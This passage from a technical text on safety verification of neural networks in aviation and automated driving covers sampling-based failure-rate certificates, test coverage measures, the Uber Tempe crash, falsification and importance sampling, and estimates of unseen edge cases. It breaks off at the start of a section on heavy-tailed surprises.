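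Suppose a network's wrong-label scores on 1,000 copies have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network errs when the score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. A normal curve has about one billionth of its area beyond that point, so the 1,000 samples appear to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but their zero-failure limit is 0.3%.

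The difference comes entirely from assuming that the curve stays normal far beyond the data. If one altered copy in 10,000 pushed the network into a different linear piece where it gave the wrong answer, the failure probability would be at least 10⁻⁴. The 1,000 samples would still have a 90% chance of including no such copy, and then the test for normality could not detect the problem. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of failures and make the network look safer than it is.

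They also report a comparison of RoMA with an exact method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. The exact method took hours to calculate the share of failures by dividing the input region into smaller and smaller parts. RoMA's estimates took less than 16 minutes and differed from the exact values by less than 1%. In a similar comparison on a language model, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of altered inputs were harmless, and the true figure was 94.61%. These results are good evidence that RoMA can measure failure rates of a few per cent, but they provide little support for estimates near 10⁻⁹, because an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times as large as the failure rate itself.

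gRoMA repeats the procedure for randomly chosen images of one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality for the random choice of images. The margin does not allow for a wrong curve.

### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 that regulators certify networks with RoMA and gRoMA. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the network must withstand. The developer then uses the tools to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, and the network passes if that limit is low enough. The developer can't choose the threshold after seeing the result, and anyone with access to the network can repeat the test without knowing its weights.

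Levy and Perl's example is a camera network for emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They say Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of images needed at 99% confidence, but don't state the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, it would be ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures would need 4.6 billion images, provided the network failed on none of them. Levy and Perl concede the inequality is very conservative, and report no measured failure rate for the braking network.

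The tools also calculate a probability per image, while the limit is per hour, so at ten images a second the test is 36,000 times too lenient. More seriously, the test starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear, unaltered images could still pass, because the calculation excludes the images in which it misses them.

The certificate also depends on the chosen range of inputs and on how often each kind occurs. Levy and Perl divide the braking problem into glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and weight the failure rate for each by its estimated frequency in use. Suppose glare affects 1% of images, and the simulated glare leaves out the strongest tenth of real glare. One image in 1,000 is then outside the certified range. The network could fail on all of these images, a failure rate of 10⁻³, and still have a valid certificate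 for 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl accept that a badly chosen range can produce such a certificate, and propose a runtime monitor to detect inputs outside the range. The certificate would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in actual driving only if the monitor missed no more than about one in a million of the images with the strongest glare.

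## How much of the operating domain do the tests cover?

A Monte Carlo campaign can put an upper bound on a component's failure rate without testing most of the conditions in its operating domain. An engineer who has to make a claim about every condition, or find the conditions that no test has reached, also needs to measure coverage. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests exercise, and the set might contain regions of the input space, combinations of conditions or the network's neurons. Tests that cover all of one set may cover very little of another.

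### How far apart the tests can be

Suppose a controller's command has to stay below a limit, and in one test it is below the limit by a margin m. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by some distance changes the command by at most L times that distance. An engineer who knows L can therefore conclude that the command stays below the limit for every input within m/L of the test. If every point in the domain lies within m/L of such a test, the tests prove that the command never passes the limit.

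Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any single input. With a margin m of 1° and a Lipschitz constant L of 20° per unit, m/L is 0.05. Each test covers 0.05 on either side, a tenth of each input's range, so covering the domain takes ten tests with one input and 10ᵈ with d inputs.

| Number of inputs | Tests needed | Time at a million tests per second |
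|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 7 | 10⁷ | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

If L refers to straight-line distance instead, the grid has to be finer, because a cell's corners are farther from its centre than its sides are. Four inputs then need 20 values each, or 160,000 tests. Running that many is still easy for a network as small as the rendezvous controller, but no grid can cover the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

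The margin also varies across the domain. Where the command is close to its limit, m is small and the tests have to be closer together. For a classifier, the margin is the gap between its two highest scores. This gap shrinks to zero at the boundary between two labels, so the tests always leave a strip along that boundary uncovered.

The harder problem is finding L, the steepest slope of the network anywhere in the domain. An engineer can measure the slope at many test points and take the largest value, but a steeper linear piece may lie between those points. The estimate is then too low and the proof fails. Multiplying together the largest magnification of each layer gives a safe value, but it is usually much too high. Suppose the first layer multiplies one signal by 3 and another by 0.5, and the second layer multiplies the first signal by 0.5 and the other by 3. The largest magnification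 of each layer is 3, so the product is 9, although both signals come out only 1.5 times as large.

If each of five layers inflates the estimate of L by a factor of 2 in this way, the estimate is 32 times too high. A grid for four inputs then needs 32⁴, or about a million, times as many tests. For a small ReLU network, an engineer can avoid this by listing the linear pieces and using the slope of the steepest one. For large networks, computing L exactly is generally intractable.

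### Placing a limited number of tests

Engineers who simulate whole flights can usually run only hundreds or thousands of simulations, so they have to choose which inputs to test. Random sampling leaves clusters and gaps. If an engineer divides an input's range into 50 equally probable slices and draws 50 random values, each slice has a (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of staying empty, so on average about 18 of the 50 slices get no test.

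Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by drawing exactly one value from each slice of every input's range, then combining the values of different inputs at random. The samples cover each input's range evenly, but they don't cover the combinations of inputs evenly. Dividing three inputs into five bands each gives 125 combinations, and 50 samples of either kind typically reach only about 40 of them.

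Latin hypercube sampling works best for estimating an average when the effects of the inputs are roughly additive. It is little better than random sampling at finding a failure that requires a particular combination of input values. It also makes the samples depend on each other, so the upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure no longer strictly applies.

In a designed experiment, the engineer chooses a few levels of each input. With a low and a high level for altitude, speed and angle, there are eight combinations to fly. Comparing the four flights at high altitude with the four at low altitude gives the effect of altitude, and the engineer can use the same eight flights to check whether altitude matters more at high speed. This is efficient if the response changes steadily between the levels, but it can't detect a failure that occurs only in the middle of the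 range.

### Testing a descent controller

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (2022), Raz, Nolan and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to look for the limits of a guidance network that steers an unpowered high-speed passenger vehicle through an emergency descent. The vehicle starts in level flight at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 3 km/s. It must descend to 3 km as fast as possible and end in nearly level flight.

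Once a second, the network receives the time, altitude, speed and flight path angle (the angle between the vehicle's path and the horizontal) and outputs one of 11 angles of attack between −20° and 20°. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and training makes those that lead to higher rewards more likely. From the nominal start, its descent takes 35.5 seconds, compared with 27.1 for the optimal trajectory.

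A Lipschitz grid would be useless for this controller because the controller's Lipschitz constant, L, is infinite. The commanded angle jumps by at least 4° whenever it changes, however small the change in the vehicle's state.

Raz and colleagues first changed the vehicle's starting altitude, speed and flight path angle one at a time, by up to 30%. The vehicle still reached its target with the speeds and angles they tried, but not from the higher altitudes. They then varied all three together in 50 Latin hypercube samples, with standard deviations of 8 km, 0.8 km/s and 5.33°. In separate tests, they disturbed the network's commands and its altitude readings.

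| What they disturbed | Tolerated | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting altitude | ±5% (28.5 to 31.5 km) | Above 5% |
| Starting speed | ±20% (2.4 to 3.6 km/s) | Above 20% |
| Starting flight path angle | ±10% | Above 10% |
| Angle of attack, random error | ±2° | At ±4°, after 1,000 runs |
| Angle of attack, overridden for 5 s | In the first 20 s | After 25 s |
| Altitude reading, overwritten for 10 s | In the first 20 s, if less than twice the true value | Between 20 and 40 s |

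The tolerated range of starting altitudes is narrow. Every test flight that started within 1.5 km of the nominal altitude succeeded, but only about 24% of the training flights started that close, because their starting altitudes had a standard deviation of 5 km. An engineer therefore can't use the range of the training data as the operating envelope.

The ranges are also less certain than they look. A success rate of 100% here means that all 50 flights succeeded. If the flights were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 5.8%, so verifying a requirement of 99% success would take about six times as many flights. The range for the flight path angle is hard to use because the nominal angle is 0° and Raz and colleagues don't state what the 10% is a percentage of.

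None of the tests varied the vehicle's mass, lift or drag, disturbed the speed reading, or combined a high starting altitude with a faulty altitude reading. The ranges therefore apply to one vehicle model with one kind of disturbance at a time. Raz and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise is not exhaustive, and hope to use such ranges to set requirements for the sensors and the flight control system. An engineer who did so would have to repeat the tests for a heavier vehicle.

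Raz and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which ranked altitude as the input with the most influence on the chosen angle. This matches the narrow range of tolerated starting altitudes. But false altitude readings did little harm early in the flight, so an input with a large influence on the command need not have a large influence on the outcome. They explain that a different starting altitude changes the flight itself, whereas a false reading changes only what the network receives.

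### Covering combinations of conditions

Many conditions in an ODD come in categories, such as dry, damp and wet runways. With 15 such factors at three levels each, there are 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 combinations, and testing them all at one run per second would take 166 days. Pairwise testing requires only that, for any two factors, each of the nine pairs of levels occurs in at least one run. There are 105 pairs of factors and so 945 pairs of levels, but each run covers 105 of those 945.

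Eighteen runs are enough to cover every pair of levels for any two of the 15 factors. The engineer starts with four patterns of nine settings, chosen so that any two patterns together contain all nine pairs of levels. The engineer then places the factors in a 4 × 4 square and assigns a different pattern to each row, and likewise to each column. Each factor follows its row's pattern in the first nine runs and its column's pattern in the other nine. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so they follow different patterns in at least one set of nine runs, and all nine pairs of their levels occur. Some arrays achieve the same coverage in slightly fewer runs.

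Pairwise coverage can miss failures that depend on three or more factors. Any three factors have 27 combinations of levels, and 18 runs can include at most 18 of them. If a detector fails only when the sun is low and the runway is both wet and narrow, the array may miss the failure. The array also omits values between the chosen levels. And if the detector fails in 30% of approaches with a low sun and a wet runway, a single test of that combination has a 70% chance of passing.

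Random runs are a good alternative to a pairwise array here. If every level is equally likely, 84 random runs have at least a 95% chance of covering all 945 pairs. If none of them fails, they also show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that mix of conditions is at most about 3.5%. The array can't give such a bound because its runs aren't a random sample. Pairwise arrays are most useful when each test is expensive, such as a real flight.

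### Coverage of the operational design domain

Under EASA's guidance, aviation developers' data should be complete, meaning that they cover the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative, meaning that they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds for either. In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a way to measure representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two collision-avoidance networks, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

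They started with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. They divided most parameters' ranges into 100 bins, calculated the share of bins that contained any data, and compared the proportions in the bins with a target distribution. They measured the mismatch with relative entropy and Cramér's V, both of which are zero for a perfect match. They proposed treating values of at least 0.5 for relative entropy and 0.4 for Cramér's V as failures.

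| Parameter | Bins with data | Relative entropy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical network) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own rate of climb | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

The data on relative altitude fill nearly 90% of the bins but still fail on relative entropy. In most encounters the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the target distribution spread them up to 2,800 feet apart in either direction. A developer who reported only the share of filled bins would have missed this mismatch.

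The conventional chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, was useless because, with so many rows, it detects negligible differences and rejects even the nearly perfect match for time to closest approach. The weakness of relative entropy is that it depends heavily on empty bins. Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a nominal share of one in a million. A bin that should hold 1% of the data but holds none then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) = 0.09, and seven such bins are enough to cause a failure.

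A failing score may also mean that the target is wrong. Stefani and colleagues based their targets on expert judgment, and they accept that real encounters probably cluster at small differences in altitude. The data could then be more realistic than the target, and only recordings of real air traffic would show whether it is.

Full coverage also depends on what the developer leaves out of the ODD. The simulations fixed the aircraft's own speed at 865 feet per second and kept the other aircraft level in the vertical encounters. Counting filled bins won't show that encounters with a climbing aircraft are missing, because the other aircraft's climb rate has only one allowed value.

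Stefani and colleagues check each parameter separately and leave combinations to a companion paper on completeness. The bins of the horizontal network's five varying parameters form 2 billion combinations, so 1.97 million rows can cover at most 0.1% of them. The rows also record successive moments of the same encounters, so there are even fewer independent cases. Each pair of parameters has at most 10,000 combinations, and EASA anticipates coverage of such pairs in its guidance.

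Other researchers have tried geometric measures, which Stefani and colleagues review. One uses the tightest convex surface around all the test points, so a new test inside the surface doesn't increase the measured coverage. Another adds up the volumes of spheres drawn around the test points, which can give a coverage above 100% when the spheres overlap. The result also depends on the radius, which is usually arbitrary. A radius of m/L would be clearly justified, but L is unknown.

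### From lines of code to neurons

In ordinary software, engineers also measure how much of the program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test has run. For the most critical aircraft software, authorities expect modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

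Suppose a program fires a thruster if the system is armed and either the target is far away or the crew has ordered an abort. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Armed | Far away | Abort | Thruster fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the system is armed, the first and third differ only in the distance, and the last two differ only in the abort order. The outcome changes within each pair. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

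An engineer learns almost nothing about a network from these measures. The program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test usually gives full statement coverage. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test.

High neuron coverage is easy to reach. If a neuron responds to one input in five, the probability that at least one of 25 random inputs activates it is 1 − 0.8²⁵ = 99.6%. So 25 inputs might activate nearly every neuron, but they can fall in at most 25 linear pieces of a ReLU network. A ReLU version of the rendezvous controller was estimated to have 27 million pieces.

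Several refinements are more demanding. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe the main ones:

- **Multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range on the training data into sections, often 1,000, and counts how many the tests reach.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts the neurons that some test drives above their highest value in training.
- **Sign-sign coverage** adapts MC/DC to networks by looking for pairs of tests in which a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.
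- **Surprise coverage** measures how much the neurons' activity in a test differs from their activity in training, and counts how much of the range of differences the tests reach.

### Does covering more neurons find more errors?

Coverage rose in early evaluations that added adversarial examples to a set of ordinary images, but adding any images raises it. When Chen and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary images to a set of 5,000, multisection coverage rose from 58.5% to 64.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to only 63.8%.

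To separate the effects, they made every test set the same size. They studied 29 cases, each pairing a method of attack with one of nine combinations of network and dataset. For each case, they assembled 500 sets of 1,000 inputs with varying shares of adversarial examples. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial examples. It is 1 if sets with higher coverage always contain more adversarial examples, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if they always contain fewer.

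Multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in one of 29 cases and a significantly negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the neuron-based measures, with a correlation of at least 0.4 in five cases. Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it on only one image classifier and one attack method, using 200 test sets. The correlation was −0.54, so test sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial examples. One small experiment can't show that this holds generally, but it gives no reason to aim for high sign-sign coverage.

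Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with moderate to very strong correlations for five of the nine combinations. But it depends heavily on its settings. In one test on handwritten digits, lowering the upper limit of its range to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs cut the correlation from 0.91 to 0.08. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on choosing this limit.

With ordinary images only, none of the measures reached a correlation of 0.4 with the share of errors. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because the share of errors varies so little between sets that a strong correlation would be hard to get even with a useful measure. The digit classifier gets 1.3% of images wrong, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take 4 by chance.

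Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, counted distinct faults instead of errors. They grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as one fault, assuming that similar images fail for the same reason. With natural images from four datasets, they found no correlation between the usual coverage measures and the number of faults.

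It is reasonable to measure coverage because it shows what the tests have missed. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which code coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to find defects, once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. Aviation authorities still expect MC/DC because it exposes code that no test has exercised. Similarly, if a neuron stays at zero in every test, its outgoing weights have had no effect on any result, so the tests can't have revealed an error in them.

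But this defence justifies only a modest use of neuron coverage. An engineer can't trace an inactive neuron to a requirement, as they could an untested line of code, and may not know what kind of image would activate it.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with a measure of how much the test images differ from each other, which correlated positively with the number of faults. A separate, already trained network represents each image as a vector of features, and the measure is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.25 if they are 30° apart, and 0 if they coincide.

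An engineer can calculate the diversity of a set of images without labelling them or running the network under test, which makes it an easy way to choose images for labelling. But the calculation doesn't include the operating domain. A very diverse set may have no images of snow, so the engineer still has to compare the set with the conditions listed in the ODD.

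## How are edge cases found, and how many remain unseen?

An edge case may involve a single extreme value, such as a gust stronger than any in the training data. Engineers can look for such cases by pushing one dispersion at a time to its limit.

Rare combinations of ordinary values are harder to find because there are so many of them. Suppose 30 conditions, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a crosswind, each occur independently in 5% of flights. Any particular three occur together in one flight in 8,000, but about 19% of flights have at least three of the 30. Flights with some rare combination are therefore common, but a developer will have seen many of the individual combinations once or never.

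Some situations go untested because nobody thought of them. If the programmers of a driving simulator never included a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, no amount of sampling or searching in that simulator will produce one.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her.

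| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
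| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object with no known movement. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it had classified the person as a pedestrian throughout, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

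When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was still about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's braking limits. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down and had been streaming a television show on her phone.

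The situation was fairly ordinary. Brick paving on the median looked like a footpath, and signs there told pedestrians not to cross. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB's list of their earlier incidents includes no collision with a pedestrian. Even if the software had never changed, 50,000 trips without such a collision would show only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 trips, by the zero-failure limit.

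The danger came from combining the classifier's changing labels with a rule for discarding earlier positions. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed this danger, though they might have shown that the labels changed.

### Searching for failures

In a random Monte Carlo campaign, nothing goes wrong on most flights. Falsification uses optimisation to look for failures directly. For the rendezvous controller, a program could start with a random flight and calculate the margin, which is how far inside the 5 m limit the spacecraft arrives. It would then change the starting position and thruster strength slightly, simulate the flight again, and keep the change if the margin shrank. A negative margin means the program has found a failure. This works well if the margin shrinks gradually towards the failure. If a small pocket of failures lies among flights with comfortable margins, changes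 in the margin won't guide the program towards it.

In adaptive stress testing, the program can choose a new disturbance at every step of the simulation, such as a gust or another pilot's turn. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a decision problem and solve it by reinforcement learning. The program collects these rewards:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
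- at the end, a fixed reward if the system has failed
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the system was from failing

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the program searches for the most likely failure. For example, it ranks a failure that needs two disturbances with a chance of 1 in 100 each (a total of −9.2) above one that needs five with a chance of 1 in 10 each (−11.5). Without this ranking, it might only find failures that no system could avoid, such as a collision with an oncoming car that swerves into the system's lane at the last moment.

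Lee and colleagues used a search program to look for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the method could be used on one because it doesn't require access to the system's internals. The program controlled only the simulator's random seeds, and could return to an earlier situation by replaying them. It ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an alert, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other when it began climbing.

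The program chose the pilots' manoeuvres to bring the aircraft together, so this 18% is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had near collisions in 0.017% of about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters. The search also doesn't show that the other 82 encounters were safe. Lee and colleagues write that a near collision may have been impossible in those encounters, or the program may have missed it.

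They also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make only one fail. An engineer could use it to find failures that retraining has introduced into a network. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than Lee and colleagues' tree search, and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adds the severity of a failure to the reward, because Lee and colleagues' reward treats all failures as equally bad.

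### Fuzzing and differential testing

Fuzzing is an older software technique in which a program makes random changes to valid inputs and checks for errors. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps a changed input for further changes if it exercises something new, which in ordinary software usually means a new part of the code. A network runs nearly the same code for every input, so *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compares the outputs of the network's neurons instead. It stores a new input if these outputs are more than a set distance from those for every stored input.

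Odena and Goodfellow used this method to look for numerical errors in a digit classifier with 98% validation accuracy. No image in the dataset caused such an error, but the fuzzer quickly found altered images that did. The researchers had deliberately included a badly written formula, so the experiment shows that the method can find a planted fault, but not how common such faults are. These errors produce the value "not a number", which could be dangerous in a controller because comparing it with a limit always gives false. A check for commands above the limit would therefore let it through.

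Fuzzing can detect such a value automatically, but it can't determine whether an altered road image should lead to a left or a right turn. Differential testing instead gives the same input to several networks built for the same task. If their outputs differ, at least one is probably wrong. *DeepXplore* describes a program that uses the networks' gradients to change an image until one network's output differs from the others'. The program also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image, but turned right into a guardrail on a slightly darker version.

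In *DeepXplore*, a program tested 15 networks and produced, on average, about one error-causing input a second on a laptop. It can't find mistakes shared by all the networks it compares, and such mistakes are common. The paper also states that the search can't guarantee that a network has no errors.

### Learning where the boundary lies

A list of separate failures does not tell an engineer where the operating envelope ends. NASA's SYSAI program tries to map the boundary between success and failure. He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, applied it to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on the wing. SYSAI works in a loop:

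1. It fits a simple statistical model, called a surrogate, to the simulations run so far.
2. It uses the surrogate to pick new test conditions, mostly near the predicted boundary.
3. It simulates those conditions, adds the results and updates the surrogate.

If a controller succeeds below some wind speed and fails above it, ten runs can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the range, because each run halves the remaining interval. An evenly spaced grid would need about a thousand runs. But a search that concentrates on a known boundary can miss a separate region of failures, so SYSAI needs to use some runs to explore away from known boundaries.

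The taxiing network was trained on images taken at 9 am. It usually succeeded between 9 am and 1 pm, but its success rate dropped sharply after that because the wing cast a shadow on the runway. In another test, a black square of 10 pixels, representing dirt on the lens, had little effect in most positions but a large effect near the horizon and the front wheel.

An edge case for a network can be an everyday situation for people, such as a sunny afternoon. SYSAI could find the problem because someone had made time of day a variable in the experiment.

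### From found failures to a failure rate

One genuine failure is enough to disprove a claim that a network never fails in some region. To learn how often the network fails, an engineer can use importance sampling, which applies importance weighting to simulated cases instead of test images. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate from n runs is

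failure probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose a violent gust occurs in one flight in 10,000, and the controller fails in 20% of flights with such a gust and in no others. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer simulates 1,000 flights, half of them with a gust, and sees about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If gusts occurred at their true rate in the simulation, the engineer would need about 5 million flights to see 100 failures.

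The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. One failure among the 500 calm flights would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Even if all 500 succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in calm flights is 0.6%, so an engineer who relied on the 100 gust failures alone would be overconfident.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to simulated traffic. They trained a network to decide when a car near the vehicle under test should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. Most moments in traffic carry no risk and would only add noise to the training, so the researchers removed these moments. In a preliminary experiment, this cut 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the steps failed to learn.

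In their basic test, the vehicle drove 400 m along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 runs with the trained traffic and 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Each crash with the trained traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, the speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

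The weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million ordinary runs. At 1.6 crashes per 10 million runs, those runs included only about 37 crashes, so the comparison can confirm agreement only to within about a third. The ordinary traffic was also simulated, using a model that Feng and colleagues built from recordings of real driving. The crash rate therefore applies to simulated traffic, which contains only the kinds of behaviour the model can produce.

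Later work has kept the approach and tried to protect it against bad guesses about what is dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) changes the behaviour of one nearby vehicle and leaves the rest driving naturally. That vehicle's manoeuvres come from a mixture of natural driving and manoeuvres that a surrogate model predicts to be dangerous. If natural driving makes up a tenth of the mixture, every natural manoeuvre keeps at least a tenth of its usual probability, so no manoeuvre has a weight above 10 and the test can still reach dangers that the surrogate missed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) retains this method.

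*TeraSim* (2025) builds accelerated testing of this kind into a traffic simulator meant to uncover unsafe events that nobody specified in advance. It argues that a set of predefined scenarios can't provide a crash rate, because the set doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. That is correct unless the developer also knows those frequencies and how much of real traffic the set leaves out.

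### Are the simulated failures realistic?

A search can find unrealistic failures and miss realistic ones, depending on what the simulator allows. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to steer against the alert before obeying it, which they say pilots do not normally do. Their simulator also had noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed an alert after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find near collisions caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the alert.

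Developers can make the search favour believable behaviour. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) trains a model to imitate human drivers and rewards the simulated attackers for driving similarly. This filters out absurd crashes, but it may also filter out strange behaviour that is real but too rare to appear in recordings of human driving. It seems better to use realism to rank failures for investigation than to discard the unlikely ones.

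A failure that depends on the simulator's graphics may disappear with a real camera, so engineers should repeat important cases on real equipment. Feng and colleagues did part of this by driving a real car on test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic. This tests the car's braking and steering without endangering anyone, but it does not test how well the cameras recognise real vehicles.

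### Does retraining remove the weakness?

Developers usually add the failures they find to the training data. *DeepXplore* reports up to 3% better accuracy after retraining on its generated images than after retraining on the same number of random or adversarial ones. Better average accuracy doesn't show that the network now handles the whole class of situations behind the failures, because it may have learned only those images and very similar ones.

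After the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This shows only that the software can handle a case its developers already knew about. The change to the tracking rule is better evidence that it can handle new cases. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, which helps with any object that is repeatedly reclassified. Retraining a network doesn't give engineers an explicit rule like that to inspect.

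Testing variations of the original case helps show whether a repair works beyond that case. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement to see whether the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have prevented the crash. This braking was inactive while Uber's system drove. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. When developers retrain a network, they can hold back whole groups of failures with a common cause from the new training data and use them for testing. They can then repeat the search for failures with the same effort. If failures of the old kind are still just as easy to find, the retraining has removed only individual cases.

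### How many types are left?

The statistician I. J. Good published a rule in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. If n₁ types occur exactly once in n observations, then

chance that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ ÷ n

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 logged flights by situation and finds 40 situations that occurred only once. The chance that the next flight brings a new situation is about 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%. This estimate comes from treating each logged flight in turn as if it were the next one. For 40 of the 10,000 flights, the situation would be new to someone who knew only the other 9,999.

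With a sample this size, the estimate is fairly precise. If another 15 situations occurred exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.24% to 0.56%. The rule does not estimate how many situations remain unseen, since either ten or ten million could account for the 0.4%.

The estimate of unseen edge cases assumes that observations are independent random draws from operating conditions that stay the same. Frames from one flight are not independent, and failures found by a directed search are not random draws, because the search targets failures. A new route or season changes the operating conditions and makes the old estimate unreliable.

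The estimate depends heavily on how the developer defines a type. If the types are detailed enough, every flight is its own type and the estimate is 100%. If everyone crossing on foot counts as "pedestrian", someone pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk doesn't count as a new type. The developer should therefore define the types before looking at the log, and make them narrow enough to separate situations that the network might handle differently.

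### The heavy tail

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, argues that fixing each surprise as it appears may never make an automated vehicle safe enough. It depends on whether a few types of surprise account for most of the total or a huge number of very rare types do, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Here are two imaginary vehicles that each meet one surprise per 1,000 hours:

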